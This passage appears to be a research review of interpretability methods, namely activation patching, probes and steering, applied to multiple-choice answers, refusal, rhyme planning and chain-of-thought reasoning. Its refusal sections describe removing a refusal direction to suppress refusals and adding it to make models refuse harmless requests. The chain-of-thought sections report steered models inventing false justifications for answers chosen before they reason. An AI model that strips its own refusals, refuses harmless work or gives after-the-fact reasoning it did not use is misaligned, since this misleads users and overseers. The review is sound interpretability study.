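The symbol-aligned results still show that the marks affect the answer. Changing one direction at two line breaks, several tokens before the decision token, closed between 38% and 87% of the gap in the answer's logit. Some of what the models compute about each option before they reach "Answer: (" evidently affects which answer they give.

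The whole-state patches suggest that some of the binding also happens early. When only the letters are swapped, white's line has the same content and the same place in both prompts, so its state can differ only because of the letters. Copying the clean states to the lines with the same content gave a score of 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. The states at the ends of the options must therefore include information about their letters that later computation uses. This fits the probe results if each line carries its own letter but the model selects the winner's letter only at the end of the prompt.

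One entry in the table needs caution. In Llama, with contents swapped and the patch following the letter, changing one direction scored 0.75 but replacing the whole state scored only 0.18. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole state clashes with the text around it, while the smaller change leaves most of the state intact. That is plausible, but changing the one direction could also be activating a dormant route, one the model doesn't normally use.

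### An early decision or an unused signal

The probes could identify the winning option at the last line break, but patching along their directions there had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues interpret this as a decision that the model has made but not yet converted into a form that controls the output. Alternatively, the model may never use the signal at that line break. The decision token could collect the marks directly from the individual options, and the winner would be readable at the line break only because attention there had collected the same marks.

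The patching results are inconclusive, partly because half of them could not have shown an effect. When only the letters are swapped, the winning option keeps its place in the list. The state at the last line break encodes that place, so that encoded value is about the same in both runs, and patching it changes little whether or not the model uses it. Swapping the contents does change the winner's place, but patching still had a negligible effect, which is evidence against a single early decision stored in the patched directions. However, the patch left the lines of the individual options corrupted, so the decision token could still read the wrong marks from them.

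The causal evidence is therefore stronger for marks on individual options than for an early commitment to one answer. Blocking attention from the tokens of "Answer: (" to the last line break would be a more direct test. If the model still answered correctly, the summary at that line break would not be necessary, although other tokens might hold copies of it.

The two sets of patches also differ in size, since the marks on the options occupy one direction and the four-way probe spans up to four. Wong and colleagues warn against treating a difference in effect between them as a difference in how real the underlying signals are, because a patch that covers too few dimensions may miss part of a signal. Here the smaller patch had the larger effect, so too few dimensions alone probably don't explain the null result at the last line break. But the smaller patch changed two tokens, while the larger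 changed only one. The probe may also have found directions that predict the winner well but aren't the ones the model uses.

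## Refusing or complying

A multiple-choice answer such as "B" is a single token, but a refusal may run to fifty, and the output at the decision token determines only the first. A patch that changes the first token may therefore leave the rest of the reply unchanged. Good prompt pairs are also harder to build, because a request that a model refuses usually differs in topic from one that it answers. A patch between the two may carry over the topic rather than the decision.

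### When a patch changes only the first word

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) patched states from "How to make a bomb?" into "How to make a cake?" in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It measured how strongly each patch made the model favour the words "I'm sorry", and checked whether the model then wrote a full refusal. Some patches scored well on the first measure but didn't produce a refusal, because the model began with "I'm" and continued with "happy".

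The architecture makes this kind of result likely. Replacing the decision token's state after the last layer always produces the donor's first token, here "I" (the tokenizer splits "I'm" in two). The model then appends that token and runs again on a prompt that is still about a cake. New tokens can read a patched state only in the layers above the patch, so a patch after the last layer affects the rest of the reply only through "I". Such a patch therefore guarantees the donor's answer when that answer is a single letter, but it guarantees only the first token of a refusal. A patch in the middle layers can influence the whole reply if the program keeps the patched state in memory while the model writes.

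Many studies still read refusal from the first token, since one run takes far less compute than generating a reply. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the margin between refusing openers, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and compliant ones, such as "Sure", "Here" and "To". For Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant replies began with "I". Sixty of those compliant replies came from runs with an intervention. Including them matters because an intervention could change how a model opens its replies, and a proxy that worked on the intact model could then fail.

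Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, checked their proxy on many more replies to open-ended questions.

| Model | Openers counted as refusal | Share of refusals that begin with them | Share of other replies that begin with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 |

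Refusals were rare, so despite these high percentages, even a small error rate among the other replies can produce a sizable share of the replies that the proxy counts as refusals. In Qwen, about 354 refusals and 232 other replies began with one of the two openers, so around 40% of the replies that the proxy would count as refusals were something else. For Llama the figure is about 13%. The proxy is more reliable on questions that the model usually refuses than on the whole set.

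A list of openers may also fail on another model or task. Llama's most common opener for other replies to these questions was "The", which began 31% of them. The audio study's list of compliant openers doesn't include "The", so a margin built from that list would leave out these compliant replies.

Some replies neither refuse outright nor comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) sorts Gemma-2-9B-IT's replies into formal refusals, deflections (which change the subject or the framing) and everything else. Ablating one group of refusal-related features at layer 31 cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but 15% of the replies were now deflections and only 10% fell into neither category. A metric that searches for "I cannot" would count all 25% as compliance.

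An effect can also build up over the course of a reply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes adding a direction associated with harmful requests to a multilingual model at layer 10. In a single pass, this raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at that layer, but the gain faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the direction again at every generated token did produce refusals, with a recovery of 0.65. The paper concludes that refusal takes shape over successive tokens rather than in one pass. But repeating the intervention also makes it stronger, so the result may depend as much on the intervention's strength as on when the choice is settled.

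### Prompt pairs that separate the decision from the topic

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026), a probe distinguished harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused from harmless ones that it refused by mistake. The probe was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer onward, before the model could have computed much about the meaning of either request. Maskey and colleagues point out that the two groups came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have picked up vocabulary. The effect of patching between two such prompts may also come from differences in vocabulary.

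Researchers can hold some of these differences fixed, but each kind of pair leaves others in place.

| Pair | What stays the same | What still differs besides the decision |
|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" | Sentence structure and usually length | Topic and harmfulness |
| "How do I kill the lights in my room?" and the same question about a person | The alarming word | Meaning and harmfulness |
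| Two harmless requests for a translation, one refused by mistake | Task and harmlessness | The text to translate |
| One question with and without answer options | Subject matter | Length, format and the permitted answers |

The XSTest benchmark supplies pairs of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. Pairs of harmless requests, one of which the model refuses, come closest to isolating the decision, because a difference in harmfulness cannot explain the result. These pairs are scarce because a well-trained model seldom refuses harmless requests. They also involve mistaken refusals, which may arise differently from correct ones.

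The wording of the patched reply helps show what the patch carried over. Suppose a state from the question about a bomb is patched into the question about a cake. If the model declines to help with cakes, the patch probably carried over a tendency to refuse. If it declines to help with bombs, the patch carried over the topic, and later layers may have computed the refusal from it. A useful control is to patch from a question on the same topic that the model answers, such as one about the history of bombs. If this also causes a refusal, the topic alone is enough to cause one.

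### The decision token in a chat template

In Llama 3's chat template, five tokens separate the user's request from the model's reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that label the next turn as the assistant's, and a blank line, which is the decision token. When Qwen3's reasoning mode is off, its template adds an empty pair of reasoning tags after the label, so its decision token comes after those tags.

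These tokens are the same for every request, so the researcher can patch between requests of different lengths by matching the end-of-turn marker in one run with the same marker in the other.

The tokens have no content of their own, but the model can store information at their positions. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that attend strongly from the start of the reply to the empty reasoning span when the request is harmful. Removing these heads lowered the refusal rate more than removing random heads did.

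Some studies use a neighbouring token and describe it in similar terms. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues call the state just before the reply the "decision state", but in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 they read it at the second-to-last token of the prompt. That token is a reasonable place to measure a direction, but using it for a patching sweep would be misleading because a patch there after the last layer has no effect on the reply.

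### One direction for refusal

Most of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and each template token after the instruction, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other gave a candidate direction for each layer and token, and they kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to one request, such as whether it concerns a bomb or a stolen password, but keeps what the harmful requests have in common, including both their harmfulness and the model's tendency to refuse them.

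Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates across the models, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The reply was still about yoga, so the added vector evidently didn't carry a topic of its own.

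These results show that the direction affects the choice, which a probe alone could not establish, but they do not locate the decision at one token. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position, and added it at one layer but every position. The results would look the same whether the decisive step came at the harmful word, at the end of the request or at the decision token. Measuring the direction at template tokens does not locate the decision there either, because a direction measured at one position can have its effect at another.

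### Several directions and the same behaviour

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues argued that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. They found several independent directions that can each control it. They described these directions as spanning a cone, meaning that mixtures of them also control refusal.

Joad and colleagues looked beyond harmful requests and computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, that ask for something the model cannot do, or that treat it as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

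Adding any one of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. This agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because any directions added strongly enough to make a model refuse nearly everything will produce similar refusal rates. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence that the directions have similar effects. The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. The one for requests that humanise the model made it stress that it is not human, while the one for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

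Removing directions gave less uniform results. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. On a mixed set of requests, removing a single category's direction reversed 0% to 74% of the refusals, depending on the category and the model. Because this range is so wide, details of how they extracted each direction may matter as much as the category. They describe these interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and do not claim to have shown that it mediates refusal.

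The number of directions that represent refusal is a separate question from where the model settles on refusing. Patching the whole state at one position copies every direction at once, so it can find the right layer even if several directions contribute to refusal. Patching along only one direction may fail at the right layer because it doesn't copy the others.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

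A model might represent a request's harmfulness at one token and its own refusal at another. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by examining harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. Harmfulness and refusal do not occur together in these mistakes.

At each layer, they compared the states for these mistakes with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused-harmful average at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the accepted-harmless average at the decision token. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse. The states therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and at the decision token by whether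 the model was about to refuse or comply.

Some of the grouping by refusal at the decision token is unavoidable, because in the last layers the state there has to reflect the first word of the reply. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, however, the grouping already appeared in early layers, which is more informative. In Llama 2 it appeared only in later layers.

To test causation, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the states at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the decision token. Adding either could make the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate at the best layer was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To distinguish the two directions, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly"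 for yes and "No" for no. The answer for a harmful request is then the agreeable word, not the one that resembles a refusal. The table shows what each account predicts for a harmless request, which the model normally answers with "No".

| Intervention | Answer if the direction represents harm | Answer if it represents refusing | Result in Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" |
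| Add the refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Subtract the refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Tends towards "Certainly" |

The most telling result is in the last row, where subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tended to make the model answer that the request could cause harm. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely. The result fits a direction that pushes towards words of refusal or agreement, whatever they mean in context. It also suggests that in the yoga example, the push towards refusing may have come first and the model then supplied a danger to justify it.

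Zhao and colleagues added each vector at every instruction token, so this test can distinguish the two directions but can't separate the effects of the two positions. Their evidence that refusal depends on the template tokens comes from leaving those tokens out.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests with the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
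| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The drop in Llama 3 is large, but all three models still refused most of the requests, so they do not need those tokens to refuse. A prompt that lacks them is also unlike the conversations that developers train chat models on, and this alone could weaken refusal.

### Patching single positions and heads

Hu and colleagues came closer to a sweep, patching three neighbouring layers at a time in 40 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and aligning the results on the harmful word. They counted a patch as successful only if the model wrote a refusal. At the harmful word, patches worked from the early layers onward, as they must where the two prompts differ. Just after it, patches had little effect in the early layers but a strong effect in the middle layers. Further along the prompt, the most effective layer was deeper, which suggests that information passes from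 token to token through successive layers. The effect also weakened along the prompt, then rose again at the decision token but stayed below its earlier peak.

They interpret the peak as the point where the model forms its decision to refuse. In "How to make a bomb?", however, the token after the harmful word is the question mark, which is also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness rather than refusal. A patch there may only transfer the information that the request is dangerous, or that it concerns a bomb, with the decision made in later layers. If the prompts in a pair differ in topic, patching cannot distinguish these possibilities.

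Counting only full refusals understates the effect of late patches at the decision token, because the model continues its reply from a prompt about a cake. The weaker effect measured at that token therefore does not show that the choice of the first word depends less on it. It is better evidence about what sustains a refusal once it has begun.

Maskey and colleagues patched single attention heads at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They paired a request the model refused with one it answered, copied one head's output from the answered request into the refused one, and checked whether the refusal disappeared.

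| Head (layer.head) | Mistaken refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 29.15, 29.18 and 30.11 | 3 of 49 each (6.1%) | 0 of 10 |
| 25.23 and 27.31 | 2 of 49 each (4.1%) | 0 of 10 |

They conclude that refusal is spread over many late heads, and describe the numbers as indicative only. In Olmo, by contrast, a single head carried most of the effect on the choice of letter. But a count of reversals can miss heads that act jointly or whose role other heads can take over. The sample of ten correct refusals is also too small to rule out much, since a head that reversed a quarter of such refusals would still reverse none of the ten about 6% of the time. Reporting the change in the margin between refusing and complying openers would have shown partial effects.

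### Forcing a letter instead of a refusal

Epifantsev and colleagues studied a case in which refusal and the choice of a letter compete for the same decision token. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the questions when the options were removed. When the options were restored and the models were told to reply with only a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs. The models were about as accurate on those questions as on the others.

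They followed the two outcomes through the layers with a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a trained correction at each layer.

| What rises at the decision token | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter, with options | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Probability of a refusal's first word, without options | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

With options, the probability of "I", the first word of a refusal, stayed near zero at every layer. Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the model commits to a letter quickly and that this suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. The rise in the letter's probability is consistent with the middle-layer mechanism found by patching in other models. The low probability of "I" is weaker evidence, because they trained a separate lens for each format. Each lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is almost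 never "I" when there are options, so the lens could assign "I" a low probability at every layer even if the state contains a tendency to refuse.

Their causal evidence comes from removing the ten heads in Llama that most raise the letters' logits. On questions the model usually refuses in open-ended form, this lowered the correct letter's average probability from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of "I" from about 0.008 to 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

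The correct letter went from about 96 times as probable as "I" to 13 times, a drop of roughly 2 in the logit margin, which is not negligible. The model would still nearly always answer with a letter, however, and the rise in "I" may not involve refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues ranked the heads by their summed effect on A, B, C and D, which favours heads that make the model produce some letter over heads that select the right one. Suppose the four letters together had 97% of the probability before the ablation, and removing the heads lowered all four logits equally. If the correct letter then fell from 0.77 to 0.65, the letters' total would fall to about 82%, and the share for all other tokens would grow from 3% to 18%. Every other token would become six times as probable, so "I" would rise from 0.008 to about 0.05 without any change in the model's tendency to refuse.

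The random-head control does not rule out this explanation, because removing random heads does not lower the logits of the answer letters. A better control would check whether "I" gained more than other opening words, such as "The". The proxy also needs to be validated for this setting, because it was tested on open-ended replies from the intact model. After a multiple-choice question, "I" could begin "I think the answer is C" rather than a refusal.

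The heads also lie in about layers 24 to 31, well after the letter becomes the favourite, so removing them cannot test whether the early commitment prevents refusal from forming. Refusal already looked weaker before that commitment. At layer 11, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions and 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions with options. The letter becomes the favourite later, in layers 15 to 18, so that cannot have caused the difference, although earlier steps in processing the options might have.

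The ablation also did not bring back "I" in Qwen, or in Llama when the system prompt demanded a letter. The result shows that, under one prompt, some late heads in Llama help keep the letters ahead of "I", but the shift is too small and conditional to establish that selecting an answer suppresses refusal.

The evidence that the instruction matters is much stronger. When the prompt listed the options but did not tell the model to answer with a letter, the average probability of "I" was about 0.5 on the questions that Llama usually refuses. Adding that instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message lowered the probability to about 0.05, and three different wordings gave similar results. Merely telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Patching the decision token's state from the run without the instruction into the run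 with it, one layer at a time, would show where the two outcomes diverge. The full replies would show whether the model then refuses.

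## When the choice is made before the decision token

A late patch at the decision token changes the answer even if the model made its choice much earlier and carried the result forward. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give the example of a model that reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and completes the couplet with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The decision token for the rhyme is "the", just before "night". The model may work out the rhyme at that token by attending to "fright" in the line above, or it may have settled on the rhyme at the line break, before writing any of the second line.

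### Telling an early choice from a late one

To find out, a researcher can leave the word "fright" unchanged and patch only the line break, one layer at a time, with states from a couplet whose first line ends in "fear". If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the model uses something it computed at the line break. If nothing changes, the model may be reading "fright" directly, or information from "fright" may have reached the line break again in a layer above the patch. Patching the line break in all layers at once rules out the second possibility.

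Patching the line break and the decision token together, after the same layer, shows whether any other position still matters. If patching a set of positions gives a recovery of 1, those positions hold all the information that later layers need from the other prompt. Suppose the line break alone gives 0.4, the decision token alone gives 0.5, and both together give 1. Then the information has only partly moved from the line break to the decision token by that layer, and no third position is needed. If both together give only 0.6, later layers probably still use information from another position, such as that of the word "fright".

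The researcher can also block attention between tokens instead of patching their states. Setting the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax gives the earlier token zero weight. Tokens between the line break and the decision token could relay the information, so the researcher has to stop them from attending to the line break too. Blocking also shifts attention onto other tokens, which may itself disrupt the model, so blocking attention to an irrelevant token, such as a comma, is a useful control.

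| Experiment | If later words read the rhyme from the line break | If the line break holds an unused copy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the line break in all layers | The donor's rhyme appears | The original rhyme stays |
| Patch "fright" only after the line break has read it | The original rhyme stays | The donor's rhyme appears |
| Stop later words from attending to the line break | The rhyme disappears | The original rhyme stays |

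These experiments find information that the answer depends on. That information may be a choice the model has already made or only something it will use to make one. For example, the activations at the line break could encode the word "night", or only the sound that the last word must have.

### Where models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word each model later wrote, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this lead in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

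They then patched in states from couplets with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line rhymed with the donor's word. The table gives the results for four of the models from patching one position in all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

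Only Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, showed a substantial effect at the line break. In single-layer tests, patching the rhyme word controlled the result in the early layers but lost its influence around layer 30. Patching the line break then became effective, with success peaking at 63% in layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked at every layer, so these models evidently still use that word while they write the second line.

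The patching results come from only five prompt pairs, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A larger experiment showed the same handoff, with success rates of 85–95% at the line break. It added the average difference between the states for two rhymes instead of swapping states. Gemma also has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Qwen and Llama combine them. This cannot fully explain why some models show the handoff and others do not, because the smaller Gemma models also keep the tokens separate and show none.

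Any word with the donor's rhyme sound counted as a success. In one case the donor's line ended in "night", and the patched model finished with "a strange and eerie light". The study therefore locates where the model settles on a rhyme sound, but the model may still choose between "light" and "bright" at the decision token.

Other studies suggest that model size does not determine where a model chooses its rhyme. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words at the line break, and that changing those representations changes how the next line ends. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller and older Gemma model appears to use the line break, while Gemma-3-12B does not. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes larger models that begin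 the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme when they detect that the line is about to end.

### The five heads behind the handoff

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first patched attention heads there one at a time, which had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five together produced the donor's rhyme 46% of the time.

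Those patches used everything the heads computed in the donor run. To isolate the route from the rhyme word, Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting these outputs into an otherwise unchanged run produced the donor's rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole state at the best layer. Random heads, heads that attend to the comma, and the MLPs at the line break had no effect.

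The 90% figure is less precise than it sounds, because both rates come from the same five prompt pairs and five heads was the best of several set sizes. The rate fell to 47% with ten heads and to 32% with fifteen. The jump between three heads and five may also be partly due to the measure, since a count of finished rhymes, like a flip rate, changes only when a patch passes a threshold.

### Readable information that has no effect

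In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break, but patching that position in every layer almost never changed the rhyme. This can happen if the line break attends to the earlier word "fright" and stores information about it that the model doesn't use at later tokens. The early signal for the winning option in multiple-choice questions may also be information that the model doesn't use later.

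In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between causality and decodability in a vision model that counts objects. The model treats each patch of an image as a token and collects its answer in an extra token called CLS, which plays much the same role as the decision token. Huang and Chang compared an image containing two objects with a copy that had one object removed.

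| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does activation patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Remaining object, final layers | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The remaining object looks the same in both images, but copying its middle-layer state from the image with two objects made the model answer 2 instead of 1. Its state must therefore contain something about the rest of the image. The probe may have failed to detect this because it had to distinguish all counts from 1 to 10, which is harder than changing the model's answer from 1 to 2.

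The architecture explains some of the mismatch. Object tokens cannot affect the answer once CLS no longer attends to them, however much information they contain. It is harder to interpret why patching CLS in the middle layers fails. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers may still add new information from the other tokens to CLS, which would override the patch. The model could therefore use the early count in CLS during an ordinary run even though patching CLS at one layer has no effect. Patching CLS and the object tokens together at the same layer would help test this.

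### Answers formed before written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. The decision token comes after the reasoning, but the model may already favour an answer when the reasoning starts.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, an ICML workshop paper, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They trained probes on the model's internal state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict the answer it would give after reasoning. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

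| Task | AUC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81–0.96 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues say the models benefit most from reasoning and probably work out the answer as they write. Within that task, however, the model that gained the most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B, also had the highest AUC.

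*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* tests whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding it to the residual stream while the model writes. The abstract on the conference's website reports that this flipped over 50% of answers, while the paper says only that it "often" did so. A model reduced to guessing between two answers would also flip about half the time, and strong pushes in random directions approached that rate. The probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions of the same length in every comparison, which is better evidence that it affects the answer. In a separate test on a model trained to reason, the probe's direction and the random directions both flipped few answers.

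The steered models often generated made-up reasons for their new answers, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" to support a wrong answer about sport. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) saw similar rationalisations when they steered models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. They could predict these decisions before the models began reasoning, and steering flipped between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the test.

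Neither an accurate probe nor successful steering shows that the model uses its early state to choose the answer. Cox and colleagues added their steering vector at every token after the prompt, including those just before the answer, so it could have changed the answer without affecting any earlier choice. Patching only the colon, in all layers, would test the early state directly.

A probe may also pick up features of the question that happen to predict the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a check for this in a model that decides whether to intervene, which compares a probe on the model's states with a prediction from the text alone. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.997 and the text-only prediction had 0.621. When the model reasoned first, its states before the reasoning gave little information about the decision beyond what the text gave. Apparently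 the same model can decide before it writes anything when it answers directly, but decides while writing when it reasons first.

### Copying a conclusion from the text

Suppose a model has written "so the sentence is plausible. The best answer is: (" and must choose between "A" (implausible) and "B" (plausible). It only needs to match "plausible" to the letter B. Patching activations at the bracket would then find heads that copy or translate the stated conclusion but may have had no part in reaching it. The model could have settled on its choice anywhere between the question and the word "plausible".

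A simple test is to change "plausible" to "implausible" and leave the rest of the reasoning alone. If the answer changes too, the model is relying on the stated conclusion. Blocking attention from the final tokens to that sentence tests whether the model can answer without it.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, which flipped at most 20% of previously correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning flipped more than half on the anachronism task in every model. These models can usually answer without the written reasoning, but they often follow it when it contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. The reasoning can therefore still change an answer that a probe can read before the reasoning starts.

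To test whether an early choice affects the answer through the written reasoning, a researcher can patch the model's state before the reasoning begins and compare two continuations. In the first, the model receives its original reasoning word for word, so the patch can affect the answer only through internal states. In the second, the model writes new reasoning, so the patch can also act through the words. If the answer changes only in the second, the early state affects the answer by changing what the model writes.

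Measuring the choice during the reasoning also helps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read the logits of the possible answers after each step. The models often moved from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The steps around this change are better places to look for the choice than the last token, although a stable answer does not show which internal states produced it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes a signal for the final answer from a signal for an answer the model is just about to write, so probe results need particular care.

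The attention heads that determine a model's direct answer may not matter when the model reasons in writing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that zeroing three heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual matching task to chance. With those heads still zeroed, accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

### A claim that small models cannot reverse an early choice

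A stronger claim is that a model commits to a choice early and no later layer can correct it. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, calls this pattern "prolepsis" and reports it in two small models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. Jacopin posted the preprint in April 2026 and narrowed several claims in July, after reviews for the COLM 2026 conference. The revised version does not indicate that the conference accepted it.

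In one experiment, Gemma had to complete a verse whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed features associated with that rhyme, added a feature for "around" at each token in turn, and measured the probability of "around". The probability stayed near 0.00000005 wherever the feature was added, except at the last token of the prompt, where it reached 0.457. In the first version, Jacopin called this token a planning site, like the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the revision, Jacopin acknowledges that it is just the final prompt token and that the same intervention at the line break has no effect.

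The peak is therefore at the decision token and gives no evidence of an earlier choice. Jacopin selected features that write in the direction of particular words and added the one for "around" in the last four layers. This raises the word's logit directly when done at the final token, but has little chance of affecting it when done at an earlier token. The effect was also rare, with only nine of 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme giving the new word a probability of at least 0.1.

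To test whether the choice could be reversed, Jacopin kept adding the feature for "around" and also added one for "back" in the last three layers. The margins below follow from the reported probabilities.

| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Margin for "around" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 0.0000000008 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 0.00000012 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 0.000014 | 10.5 |

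Jacopin concludes that the commitment is irrevocable because "around" remained far more probable. But the margin fell by almost half, nearly in a straight line. If that trend continued, the two words would be equally probable at a strength of about 42. A push towards "around" also continued throughout the test, working against the correction. Jacopin cites as further evidence that a head in layer 21 did not respond to the correction, but it could not have done so because the correction began in layer 23.

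Evidence from factual recall has a similar weakness. In Llama, replacing the states of the subject's tokens in the first four layers changed 22.5% of answers, while replacing them in the last four changed none of 596. This suggests that the model had already moved the relevant information elsewhere by the last four layers. It does not show that the choice could no longer be changed, since a late patch at the final token would still change it.

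Jacopin also proposes that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, but describes this as a hypothesis, since the two models differ in more than depth. The experiments show that changing the final token can redirect some rhymes in both models, but not that either model makes an early choice that later layers cannot undo.

### Choices that run through a whole response

Some choices, such as whether to answer in verse, affect many tokens and have no single decision token. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measure such choices by scoring whole responses. They start with two prompts that call for different choices, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and record the model's response to each.

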